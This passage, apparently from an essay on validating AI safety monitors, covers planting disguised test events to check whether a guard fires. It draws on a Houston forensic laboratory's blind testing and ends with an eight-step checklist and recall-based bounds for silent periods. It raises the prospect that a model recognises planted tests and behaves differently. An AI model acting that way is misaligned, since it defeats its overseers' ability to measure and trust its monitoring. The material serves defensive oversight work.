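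Another objection is that people or models may recognize a planted event as a test and behave differently. In a 1977 study, forensic laboratories made errors more often on samples disguised as ordinary cases than on declared tests. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a laboratory in Houston hides its tests. A separate quality division prepares them with police packaging, invented names and real case numbers generated close to the date of the supposed offence. Between 2015 and 2018, it submitted 973 of them, and analysts recognized only 51. In software, sending a planted email from an account called "test" could reveal the test, and the account may already be exempt from monitoring.

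Planted events can also contaminate records. Twenty planted leaks will look like a crisis to anyone who reads the dashboard without knowing about them, and they may end up in the data used to train the next monitor. The Houston laboratory keeps its fake fingerprints in a local database and its fake DNA profiles out of the national one. Its software hides which cases are tests from everyone except the quality division, which keeps its own record. A visible "test" label would keep an AI team's records clean but reveal the test. The team can instead keep a private list of planted events, as the Houston quality division does, and subtract them after counting the alarms.

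### What to do about a guard with no recorded alarms

1. Compare the number of checks the guard ran with the number it should have run, using a count from another source.
2. Give it one blatant event directly. If it misses, repair it before doing anything else.
3. Plant a harmless copy of that event at the start of the live path and look for the alarm in the final report.
4. Plant at least 20 different events, including weak ones, along with clean cases of the same form. Write down the weakest event that the guard reliably catches.
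5. Replace the guard with a stub that approves everything and confirm that an automated test fails.
6. Schedule the planted events to run again at a fixed interval and after every change.
7. In a test environment, compare outcomes with and without the guard, and calculate its recall on events that the rest of the system would have let through.
8. Go back to the silent period. If the guard was working throughout and catches 86% of events, a period with no alarms puts a 95% upper bound of 3.0/0.86, or about 3.5, on the expected number of events. If it catches only half, the bound is 6.
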